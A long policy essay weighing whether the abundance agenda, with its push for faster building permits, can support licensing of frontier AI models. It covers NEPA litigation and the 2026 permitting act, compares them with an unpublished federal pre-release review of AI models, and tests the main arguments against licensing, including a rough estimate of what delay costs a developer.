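# Can a pro-building, deregulatory agenda coexist with licensing for frontier AI?

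## What the pro-building agenda asks for and what licensing an AI model means

The abundance agenda is the view that governments should remove obstacles to building housing, energy and infrastructure, and should get better at delivering them. Its best-known branch is YIMBY ("yes in my backyard"), the movement to legalize more housing. Proposals to license frontier AI, which come from a different debate, would require companies to get government approval before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time.

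Licensing frontier AI would add a government approval, which is the kind of requirement the abundance agenda tries to remove. The US government acted on both ideas in 2026, when Congress passed a large reform of building permits and the executive branch began deciding, without a statute, which AI models companies could release. Whether the two ideas conflict depends on what abundance supporters object to in permits and what an AI license would require.

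### The builders' complaint

In *Abundance*, the movement's best-known text, the liberal American journalists Klein and Thompson (2025) argue that the United States has chosen its shortages. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and six times by 2020. Rich countries average about 470 dwellings per thousand people; France and Italy have nearly 600, and the United States has about 425. Between 1973 and 2024, the country started and finished three nuclear reactors. Klein and Thompson partly blame Democrats for giving people money to buy scarce things while neglecting supply, which pushed prices up. They put more of the blame on environmental laws, which legislators passed in response to pollution from postwar building and which now obstruct the clean energy projects needed to address climate change.

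The laws also let more people block projects. *The Abundance Agenda Promises Everything to Everyone All at Once*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, traces this change to activists of the 1960s and 1970s such as Ralph Nader and Jane Jacobs, who distrusted both corporations and government agencies. Legislatures let citizens sue officials who skipped a study or did it poorly. Cities tightened their zoning and gave residents hearings and referendums on buildings the zoning still allowed. Each of these is a veto point, a step at which one person, body or court can stop or delay a project.

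An opponent at a veto point can stop a project, or gain leverage over it, by delaying it or threatening to. In 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, a podcast interview, Klein describes people using environmental review to slow a project until it costs too much to build, whether or not they care about the species the review is meant to protect. He says California's unions defend the state's environmental review law because the threat of a lawsuit gives them leverage over developers on labor terms. The program also describes a 2022 proposal for nearly 500 apartments on a department store's parking lot in San Francisco. The "preliminary review", which produces only a list of the required studies, hearings and permits, took more than 500 days.

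The legal theory behind much of this comes from Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) defines proceduralism as all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past to complete an action. Lawyers say these obstacles make agencies legitimate and keep private interests from capturing them, but Bagley thinks both claims are mostly myth. When congressional Republicans proposed to put major regulations through oral hearings, cross-examination and tougher judicial review, Democrats protested that this would cripple the agencies. Bagley asks why, if adding procedure cripples agencies, nobody on the left wants to remove some of the existing procedure. Klein has since embraced the argument, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank sympathetic to the movement.

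In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley wants to free regulators from procedural constraints so that agencies can write rules for banks, polluters and employers faster. Concluding that companies should need fewer permissions requires a further premise, which Bagley does not supply.

### One power line, thirteen years

American builders complain about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) more than any other law. NEPA, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It is not a permit, and an agency that has done the study may still choose the more harmful option. The requirement applies to federal decisions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these include decisions to allow or fund what other parties do.

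*Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), a paper from IFP, a pro-building think tank in Washington, describes how NEPA review works. About 95% of reviews end in a categorical exclusion, a finding that the action belongs to a class that normally does no significant harm. Fewer than 5% need a short environmental assessment, and fewer than 1% need a full environmental impact statement, which since 2023 has had a two-year deadline. Opponents can then sue, and a judge who finds the study inadequate will normally cancel the approval based on it.

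Full environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. About 41% took two years or less. Of 1,903 statements since 2010, fifteen took between 13 and 14 years. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports that agencies have since adopted 195 new categorical exclusions and that more than 60 agencies and departments have rewritten their procedures or are doing so, but it gives no newer median.

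These figures look mild compared with the rhetoric, which some people think is wrong. The Center for Progressive Reform says environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) finds that 91% of energy-related federal actions avoid the heavier reviews, and that larger solar projects tend to get more scrutiny than small ones, which is largely how the law is meant to work. But counting reviews is a poor way to measure the burden, because the 1% that need full statements include most big pipelines, highways and transmission lines. The official timeline also ends when the agency publishes its study, so it leaves out lawsuits. According to IFP, agencies win about 80% of lawsuits over full statements, but even when they win, the median wait between approval and the final court decision is nearly two years.

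Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a 102-mile power line from Dubuque, Iowa, to Dane County, Wisconsin, went through this whole process. The regional grid operator proposed the line in 2011 to strengthen the grid and carry renewable power, according to Courthouse News' *Environmentalists lose battle over massive power line on protected land* (2025). Federal review began because one of the owners wanted a federal loan and the route crossed a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. The lending agency held public meetings in the autumn of 2016 on what its study should cover. *LTE in Dodgeville Chronicle* (2016), a post on the local critic's blog Legalectric, urged readers to attend and question the routes. A lapse in federal funding later forced the agency to cancel meetings and extend the comment period, which delayed the whole schedule by eight weeks, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *Milestone Extension*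 notice. The agency finished its impact statement in October 2019. The Fish and Wildlife Service granted a right of way through the refuge in September 2020, and the government's record lists the permitting as complete.

Environmental groups sued, and while the case was pending, the Fish and Wildlife Service found that it had relied on the wrong easement documents. It revoked the permit in August 2021, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. By the time of the first injunction that autumn, the utilities had spent more than $150 million (The Daily Reporter, 2021). They then arranged to swap a parcel of their own for the 1.1-mile strip of refuge they needed. A judge blocked the swap in spring 2024, the second injunction in five years according to IFP's *We Must End the Litigation Doom Loop* (2024). After that injunction was stayed, the utilities finished the line,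 which entered service in September 2024. A year later the same judge ruled for the government but expressed sympathy for the claim that the agencies and utilities had found a loophole in the law protecting refuges.

The project took thirteen years to go from proposal to delivering power. The environmental impact statement took about three of those years, with five before it and five after. Some of the delay after 2019 came from litigation, and some came from an agency misreading its own easements, an error that repealing NEPA would not have prevented.

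The pro-building complaint is about how little an approval settles as well as how long it takes. In February 2019 a Virginia utility switched on a power line across the James River after more than seven years of permitting. Three days later a court held that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the line more thoroughly. According to IFP, the towers stayed up because a judge used his or her discretion to leave them there. SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, won federal approval in 2015 and began construction in 2023, but an appeals court revived a lawsuit against it in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal* (2025). Groom (2026), in *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*, quotes New Mexico's Senator Martin Heinrich as saying that government should be able to reach the right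 answer in five or six years instead of 17. Heinrich supports permitting reform, but he evidently still expects government to decide on projects.

### Fewer rules or a better government

The abundance agenda recommends removing rules and building state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions competently and on time. On housing or power lines, these two prescriptions mostly lead to the same policies.

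Klein leans toward state capacity. He would keep environmental law but have officials judge, within a short period, whether a project is on balance good or bad for the environment, then speed up the good ones and perhaps study the bad ones further. He doubts that a judge is better placed to decide this than the experts at the Environmental Protection Agency. He wants communities to have a voice, but thinks Americans have confused that with delay and veto. He concedes that nobody knows exactly how to strike the balance. His proposal is a form of prior approval, and it is closer to a license than NEPA is, since officials would rule on the project itself rather than on the thoroughness of the paperwork. Klein and Thompson also say that the abundance they want is not "an omnidirectional moreness". They expect government to tell valuable growth from harmful growth, which they do not trust markets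 to do alone.

Others want only the removal of rules. *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, praises the attack on regulatory barriers but rejects the turn to state capacity, because a stronger agency is worth more to whichever interest group captures it. For technology policy, it suggests rules that target performance instead of process, expiry dates for regulations, and "shot clocks" that limit how long officials may take to decide on a permit. A licensing agency could work under all of these, and a shot clock presupposes that a permit is required. But the paper also suggests moving from precautionary rules to liability, which would rule out licensing because companies could act without permission and pay for the harm they cause.

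According to Reason, abundance supporters also attack occupational licenses for day care workers and hair stylists, arguing that they protect people already in the trade and harm customers and newcomers. This objection applies even to licenses that are issued quickly, because they could still keep competitors out.

So supporters of the pro-building agenda can disagree about licensing AI. Those who mainly want fewer rules will see a license as one more veto point in an industry that has so far had few, while those who mainly want capable government might support it if an agency could judge models quickly and well.

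### From a published plan to a license to train

Many disputes about "licensing" AI are about milder forms of oversight. The table lists the forms of oversight from lightest to heaviest, and its last column matters most for defining licensing.

| Step | What the developer must do | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Publish how it tests for and limits dangerous abilities | Work continues |
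| Incident reports | Tell an authority when something goes wrong | Work continues |
| Notice to government | Announce a training run or release beforehand | Work continues |
| Pre-deployment review | Let an outside body test the model before release | Release follows the test |
| Power to block a release | Obey an order not to release | Release goes ahead |
| License to release | Obtain approval before release | No release |
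| License to train | Obtain approval before training | No training |

From here on, licensing means a rule that forbids an activity until a government approves it. The last two rows qualify, and so does a license to operate as a frontier developer, which would apply to the company instead of the model. A power to block does not qualify, however drastic its use, because the activity can go ahead unless the government acts. Under a licensing requirement, the government can stop an activity just by not approving it. Building permits work the same way, which is why builders care so much about backlogs.

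The boundary is less firm in practice than in law. A review without a deadline can work like a license, since the reviewer can delay a model by not finishing. A company that fears reprisal may also wait for consent that no law requires, which is called de facto licensing.

Advocates often expect governments to take these steps one at a time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with companies notifying the government of very large training runs. Later, companies would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plants must already do. Eventually regulators might have to approve the run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Requirements for release would tighten in a similar way, from companies sharing their own test results to independent testing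 and finally official authorization. Belfield expects the burden to stay light because the rules would cover only five to ten companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year. NEPA, by contrast, covers everything from prescribed tree-cutting to interstate highways. Belfield's estimate explicitly assumes that frontier training remains too expensive for almost everyone.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe the strictest option, which they call "approval regulation". A company would have to demonstrate safety and get government approval before training a model, again before publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let others run it themselves), and again before offering access to it over the internet. They base this on the agencies that certify aircraft designs, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. A reactor needs one permit to build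 and a separate license to operate. Mark and Scher consider approval regulation sound policy, but they warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for it. An AI licensing agency could therefore fail for much the same reasons that Bagley gives.

In the builders' stories about permits, officials must prove that they studied a project enough, more than that it is safe. Many outsiders can sue, deadlines slip, and a court can undo an approval after the money is spent. The harms at stake are mostly local and familiar, such as a spoiled view or a mile of disturbed refuge. An AI license might share all of these features or very few of them. The objections to precaution itself, and to licenses as protection for incumbents, would apply even to a fast and final license. Do the objections to permits apply to all prior approval, or only to approval with certain features?

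## What the United States did in 2026: faster building permits, unofficial approval of AI models

In 2026 the US government treated prior approval very differently for power lines and for AI models. Congress kept the permits that builders complain about but changed the rules on how long an agency may take, who may sue, what a judge may order, and when a later administration may revoke a permit. For AI models, the executive branch has published almost none of the rules it uses to decide on releases.

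### How permitting reform reached Congress

Both policies developed from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan described environmental permitting as an obstacle to data centers and recommended new categorical exclusions to speed their review under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The two recommendations conflicted little at that stage because the testing did not delay model releases.

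On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for large AI data centers, mainly those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order directed agencies to find or create exclusions for them and to offer federal land. But an executive order can only direct how agencies use powers they already have. It took a statute to shorten the time opponents have to sue or to stop judges from canceling permits, and lawsuits were a large part of what delayed Cardinal-Hickory Creek.

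Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) outlines the original bill, which covered NEPA, clean water, endangered species, historic preservation, electric transmission, energy permitting and "project certainty". In November the sponsors released a new version with what the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment* calls clarifying, conforming and technical edits. That description slightly understates the changes, since the contents list in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) includes a title on nuclear licensing that the September bill lacked.

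The Senate passed the act 62–33 on November 19. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, with most Democrats in both chambers opposed (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Most of the detailed commentary from lawyers and think tanks covers the September version, so the enacted wording may differ on some of the points below.

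### Lawsuits that no longer cancel the permit

Under the old rules, opponents had up to six years to challenge an environmental review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval and freeze construction. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days, only people who commented during the public comment period can sue, and a court that finds the review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction.

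The most useful critical account is a memo by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, reads the September bill section by section and finds further limits:

- Cases go straight to a federal appeals court, skipping the district court.
- Plaintiffs may sue only over issues they raised themselves, even if someone else raised a better one.
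- Plaintiffs must show "direct harm", a term the bill does not define.
- Judges may not issue preliminary injunctions for NEPA violations, and the permit stays in force while the agency fixes its mistakes.

Bookbinder objects to the remedy more than to the 150-day deadline for suing, since anyone who has followed a review knows by then whether to sue, and plaintiffs usually file quickly anyway. Bookbinder argues that if the worst thing that can happen to an agency is more paperwork, it has little reason to put effort into the review, and a lawsuit poses no risk to the project. Bookbinder concludes that the bill effectively repeals NEPA.

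This seems to me the right thing to worry about, though the same memo gives a reason to discount it.

Under the bill, opponents can no longer get a permit canceled over a weak review, a remedy judges were already using less and less. Bookbinder says courts had become reluctant to cancel permits because the agency usually reaches the same decision the second time. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and how thoroughly, and the bill writes that standard into law.

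Even a small chance of losing a permit after spending $150 million is expensive for a builder. Under the new rule, the judge who let the James River line keep its towers would have had to do so. Cardinal-Hickory Creek is a harder case, because its opponents also relied on the law protecting wildlife refuges. Bookbinder notes that judges could still halt a project under a statute other than NEPA if the plaintiff shows a "substantial likelihood" of winning. If that wording survived, Joule Post overstates the law's effect when it says the law ends court-ordered project shutdowns.

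### Fewer reviews, and deadlines for the rest

The act also reduces how many projects need a full review. According to Bookbinder, the September bill adds categorical exclusions, narrows the definition of a federal action that triggers NEPA, and lets a state or tribal review replace the federal one. The R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) mentions exclusions for upgrading existing gas pipelines and for "reconductoring", or putting better wires on an existing power line. These are easy cases because the towers or the pipe have already disturbed the land.

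NEPA has never required agencies to reach a particular decision, and the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) makes this explicit. The bill calls the result of a review "an informational document" and adds that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

For the reviews that remain, the September bill sets deadlines that an applicant can enforce in court. If an agency misses one, the senior career officials responsible must spend at least half their working week on the overdue review, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finishes it. Only the secretary of defense is exempt from the travel ban. Bookbinder doubts that all this is constitutional. Some deadlines are very short. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, would have 60 days to complete geothermal drilling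 permits, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*.

A deadline only helps if the agency has the staff to meet it, and the bill tries to build state capacity as well as remove rules. It includes a fund for improving permitting, a public tracker of reviews, and provisions on staffing at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission. It also gives each major permitting agency a chief environmental review and permitting officer.

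The act increases federal authority over power lines. According to the committee's fact sheet, it strengthens FERC's "backstop" power to approve major interstate lines and lets FERC process an application while the states are still reviewing it. A state that opposes a line therefore has less power to hold it up by delaying its review. This removes a veto point by giving a federal agency more power to approve lines, which a libertarian might not count as deregulation.

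Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so nobody can yet say how much time the act saves. Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, told reporters that the act would unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment, according to ABC News's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). That figure appears to cover projects waiting in line, many of which will also need financing, equipment and local consent.

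### Permits that are harder to take back

The revocation rules exist because of a fight over wind farms. Before the bill appeared, its two Democratic negotiators, Heinrich and Whitehouse, paused the talks because the Trump administration was using the permitting system to block offshore wind projects. At the time, *How to create real permitting certainty*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the litigation figures above, argued that a deal needed clear timelines for issuing permits, a ban on revoking permits for fully approved projects, and courts that could enforce both. IFP's later guide, *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), describes the problem as "political abuse" that threatens every kind of infrastructure.

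A fast permit is of little use if the next president can cancel it, and both parties had projects that could be canceled. ABC News reports that the act limits the government's ability to roll back approvals for projects that already have a final permit.

Bookbinder thinks this is the worst part of the bill. According to the memo, the September version permanently fixes the terms of every federal permit a project holds, so no agency could tighten them even if circumstances changed. It would also make those permits, and other federal laws, nearly impossible to enforce against the project. The claim about enforcement is a hostile lawyer's reading of a draft, and courts may well read the final text more narrowly. But permanently fixed terms are close to what the supporters wanted. Preventing officials from revoking permits for bad reasons also makes justified revocations harder. A strict rule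 against revocation would have protected Cardinal-Hickory Creek by leaving the Fish and Wildlife Service's mistake over the easements uncorrected.

### Data centers and the grid

The act's text is mostly about energy, but Blum calls it "very much a data center bill", since electricity is the biggest obstacle to building more data centers. They used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expects them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

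In return for faster power, the act would require federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and for any grid upgrades they make necessary (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). States could pass the money on to existing customers as lower rates, and utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate comes from the bill's sponsor and depends on how many data centers companies actually build.

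Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further, saying that a developer must supply the power for a new data center, bring the capital upfront, and make sure that electricity prices in the surrounding community do not rise. A regulator can charge a data center for its grid connection, but guaranteeing that nobody's bill goes up is much harder, because prices also depend on fuel, weather and other customers' demand.

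People who follow the industry disagree about whether the act was a win for it. Whitehouse called the act a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok", while Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". Both could be right, since a company short of electricity may be willing to pay more to get it two years sooner.

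The charge also shows one way to combine building with regulation. Congress let companies build data centers without first proving that they would be good for the grid, but made the companies pay a cost they would otherwise impose on their neighbors. This works for grid upgrades because engineers can estimate the cost and a company can pay it. It would work less well for a harm too large for any company to pay for, the kind that advocates of AI licensing have in mind.

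### Thirty days' access and no license

At first, the government's policy on AI models was much milder than licensing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, and on paper a company was free to decline the review.

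On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Claude Mythos, whose preview version Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Both models were available again on July 1.

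At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. The government cleared it for wider release in July. The administration finalized its framework in August but did not publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". In mid-October, Conner could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

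### Why a voluntary review can work like a license

The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that nobody needs a license. This is accurate as a description of the executive order. The president did not try to create a general licensing requirement for software, and could not have done so by executive order.

But ten days later, on June 12, companies saw that the government could take a leading model off the market within days of its launch. After that, a developer would have been reckless to ignore a request to wait. The GPT-5.6 preview fits this pattern, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly, and one case cannot show whether companies waited out of fear or ordinary cooperation. Still, in the summer of 2026, it looked as though a company could not in practice release a model while the government was unhappy about it.

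The legal basis also makes it harder to call the arrangement "voluntary". Export control is licensing in the strict sense, because once the Commerce Department controls an item, nobody may export it without a license. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and the department can tell a single company that it needs a license without writing an industry-wide rule. For a company with users around the world and foreign nationals on staff, a license requirement can amount to a ban on its product.

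The law may not reach that far. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company does not export anything by selling computing power over the internet, and using a model through a website looks fairly similar. Handing over the model's weights is much more clearly an export. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

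A company has few ways to challenge an export control decision. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. The department hears some appeals itself, and a company can still bring constitutional claims. Even after the new limits, opponents of a power line have more ways to challenge a federal decision in court than an AI developer has under export controls.

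Officials have decent reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. A published list of the exact tests for hacking or weapons knowledge could help a developer train its model to pass them, or show an attacker where to look. But those reasons do not explain why the public cannot know which models the framework covers, how long a review may last, or who makes the decision. Secrecy on those points also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

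Two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would replace the current arrangement with legislation. A statute could well expand the government's role by turning an informal request into a legal duty. It could also set rules like those Congress has just written for builders, who still need permits but now know more about when a decision must come and how long it will last.

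| | Building permits under the 2026 act | Frontier models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in statutes and agency procedures, which agencies must revise by June 1, 2027 | None; the framework is unpublished |
| Deadline | Set by law, and enforceable in court by the applicant in the September bill | Access for up to 30 days before release; no published deadline for a decision |
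| Decision-maker | The agency responsible for each permit, with more power for FERC over interstate lines | The Commerce Department for export controls; the framework's division of roles is unpublished |
| Appeal | Opponents who commented have 150 days to sue over a review; a court can only return it for correction | No published route under the framework; limited appeals and court review for export controls |
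| Revocation | Restricted once a project has its final permit | No published limits; Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch |

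## The case that AI licensing would repeat the mistakes of building permits

Some advocates of faster building permits think AI licensing would repeat the mistakes of permitting in a new industry. Chilson and Smith (2025), of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, advised the White House on both subjects in *Comment on Request for Information*. They asked for shorter environmental reviews, quicker grid connections and less federal licensing of small nuclear reactors, and for AI rules that were "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes a pro-growth newsletter, sees the same opposition in both debates. He describes activists against data centers as opponents of technological progress itself, and accuses the AI safety establishment of printing "permission slips".

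That is a claim about motives, and a license could work well or badly whatever its supporters' motives were. The better argument is about what happens to officials and rules once approval is compulsory. Its parts come from several writers, and together they look roughly like this:

1. An official who must approve something risks more by saying yes than by saying no.
2. Most people who lose from a delay never find out, so they do not complain.
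3. Requirements accumulate, because each one looks reasonable by itself.
4. Rules written for a few companies spread to many.
5. So a license for frontier AI would become as slow and as broad as the permits that abundance supporters want to cut, and they should oppose it for the same reasons.

### Would officials always say no?

Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said in 2026 that the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they had been proved safe, as with drugs. Chilson (2026), in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, replies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too cautious because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but not for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one.

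Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House and was about to join OpenAI, applied this to AI models on June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was off the market. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball (2026) argued that the administration had no standard for a safe release, so it would say no every time a company asked.

That prediction proved wrong within two weeks. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Fable 5 was back on sale by then. Officials had approved both models before the administration finished its framework.

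Saying no may not have been so safe for officials, because a company will complain if they keep its best product off the market. Opponents are often the best organized party in a dispute over a power line, but in a dispute over a model the applicant is, and investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Still, two approvals are not many, and because the process is secret, outsiders cannot count the releases that companies postponed or weakened before applying.

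Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that officials also may not know enough to approve or reject a model. A drug's chemistry is fixed, while a language model can behave differently across a nearly endless range of inputs. Even developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons concludes that an official certificate would give at most a false sense of security. Carpenter (2024) also finds that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are uncertain.

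This is a good objection to certifying that a model is safe in general, but a weaker one to testing for a single dangerous ability. The June executive order directed security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking skill, according to the newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Testers can miss some of a model's abilities, but if it breaks into a test network, they know it can do that.

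Congress could also change what happens when officials do nothing. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make a government test mandatory, but the test could not block a release, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). An official would gain nothing by stalling. But this solves the problem of delay by giving up the license, which Chilson could fairly count as a win.

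### Losses that nobody sees

In *From Paralysis to Progress*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, uses zoning hearings to explain why procedure favors people who already have something to protect. Homeowners attend the hearings, but the people who would live in the new apartments don't. Frazier thinks AI rules will have the same bias. The people who would benefit from a delayed model would be even harder to find, since many of them would not yet know what they would have used it for.

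Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this the "knowledge problem", following the economist Friedrich Hayek. In this view, planners can never know enough about a complex market to direct it well. In the institute's *Regulatory Issues For AI Are The Same Ones For Housing*, Thierer says AI is particularly prone to this problem. Ball adds that a delay can also hurt safety, because developers learn how to adjust a model's safeguards by watching large numbers of people use it. Ball thought some of Fable 5's safeguards were too strict, and expected that ordinary use would have shown Anthropic how to make them less of a nuisance without weakening them.

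The public loses less from a blocked product when it can use a close substitute. The June order barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, and the company turned both off for everyone in response. But its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, Fortune (2026) reported. For 19 days, Anthropic's customers lost the improvements between its newest model and the one before. Someone who needs an apartment that the city never approved has no such close substitute.

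The harm that a delay prevents is also invisible. If a hospital uses the extra weeks to repair its software, nobody learns about the attack that would otherwise have succeeded. So premise 2 is true, but we can't conclude from it whether a given delay does more harm than good. Chilson wants any safety evaluation to count the benefits it postpones, and a licensing law could require that.

### Rules that pile up and spread

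Frazier cites a New York bill on audits, reporting duties in Colorado, and a proposed AI agency in Vermont as examples of how regulation accumulates. He expects the total to produce "procedure-induced paralysis", even though each measure might seem innocuous. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills before state legislatures at the end of February 2025.

However, most bills never become law, and the laws that pass can converge. OpenAI describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the start of a harmonized approach, and Ball would like to turn them into a federal law. Frazier also wants a federal framework that could override conflicting state rules. Congress could override state rules with a federal license as easily as with any other federal framework, so the worry about fifty sets of rules is not an argument against licensing in particular.

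China is a better example. Its registry of algorithms began as a light requirement that applied after release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into a license. Something similar could happen in the United States. The June executive order disclaims licensing, but Just Security points out that it also creates the measurements a mandatory system would need.

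American courts might resist licensing more than Chinese courts would. Chilson argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. If he is right, courts could strike down a licensing requirement altogether, or at least keep officials from using it to control what models produce. Legislatures can also repeal requirements they have added, as Congress has just done in part for NEPA, though that took 56 years.

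The fourth premise is harder to answer. Belfield's estimate of five to ten licensed companies assumed that frontier training would stay expensive. Ball says that an ability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in six, twelve and eighteen months, and that this applies to Mythos too. Requiring a license for every model with that ability would cover more developers each year, including universities and startups that cannot afford lawyers as easily as Anthropic can. A government could keep the number small by licensing only the newest and largest models, but then it would no longer control the ability that worried it.

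TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that Thierer has also warned that stopping people from training unlicensed frontier models would take "Orwellian" surveillance. His warning applies mainly to licenses for training. As long as training requires huge data centers, regulators would have few places to watch, but that will change if costs fall as Ball expects. A supporter of licensing could accept all this and still want a license for the first year or two after a dangerous ability appears, to give defenders time to prepare. Such a license would need an expiry date, and the history of building permits gives little reason to expect legislators to keep to it.

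### What a month's wait costs

Ball argues that waiting is particularly expensive for AI companies. They recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. Ball gives no figure, but Anthropic's stock market filing allows a rough estimate.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would add 10% to monthly revenue, a 30-day wait would hold back about $570 million, or 3.3% of the quarter's revenue. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about the same amount, $600 million, between the second and third quarters.

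The 10% is a guess. Many customers would switch from the old model to the new one, which might add little, but a model that kept them from leaving for a competitor could be worth far more. The table shows how the result changes.

| Extra revenue from the new model | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.13 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.85 billion |
| 10% | $0.26 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.7 billion |
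| 30% | $0.79 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.1 billion |

These figures assume that the extra sales begin in full on release day, that revenue is otherwise steady, and that the company would have released the model immediately if the government had allowed it. The last assumption is often wrong, because a developer can finish its own tests while the government runs others. Only the days after the developer is ready should count as delay.

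Assuming steady revenue understates the cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, or nearly 14% a month. If that growth came entirely from new models and every release slipped by a month, revenue would always be a month behind, and so about 12% lower. On a $17 billion quarter, that is roughly $2 billion. But growth also depends on computing capacity, and Anthropic was buying some of that at high short-term prices, so new models were probably not the only thing limiting its sales.

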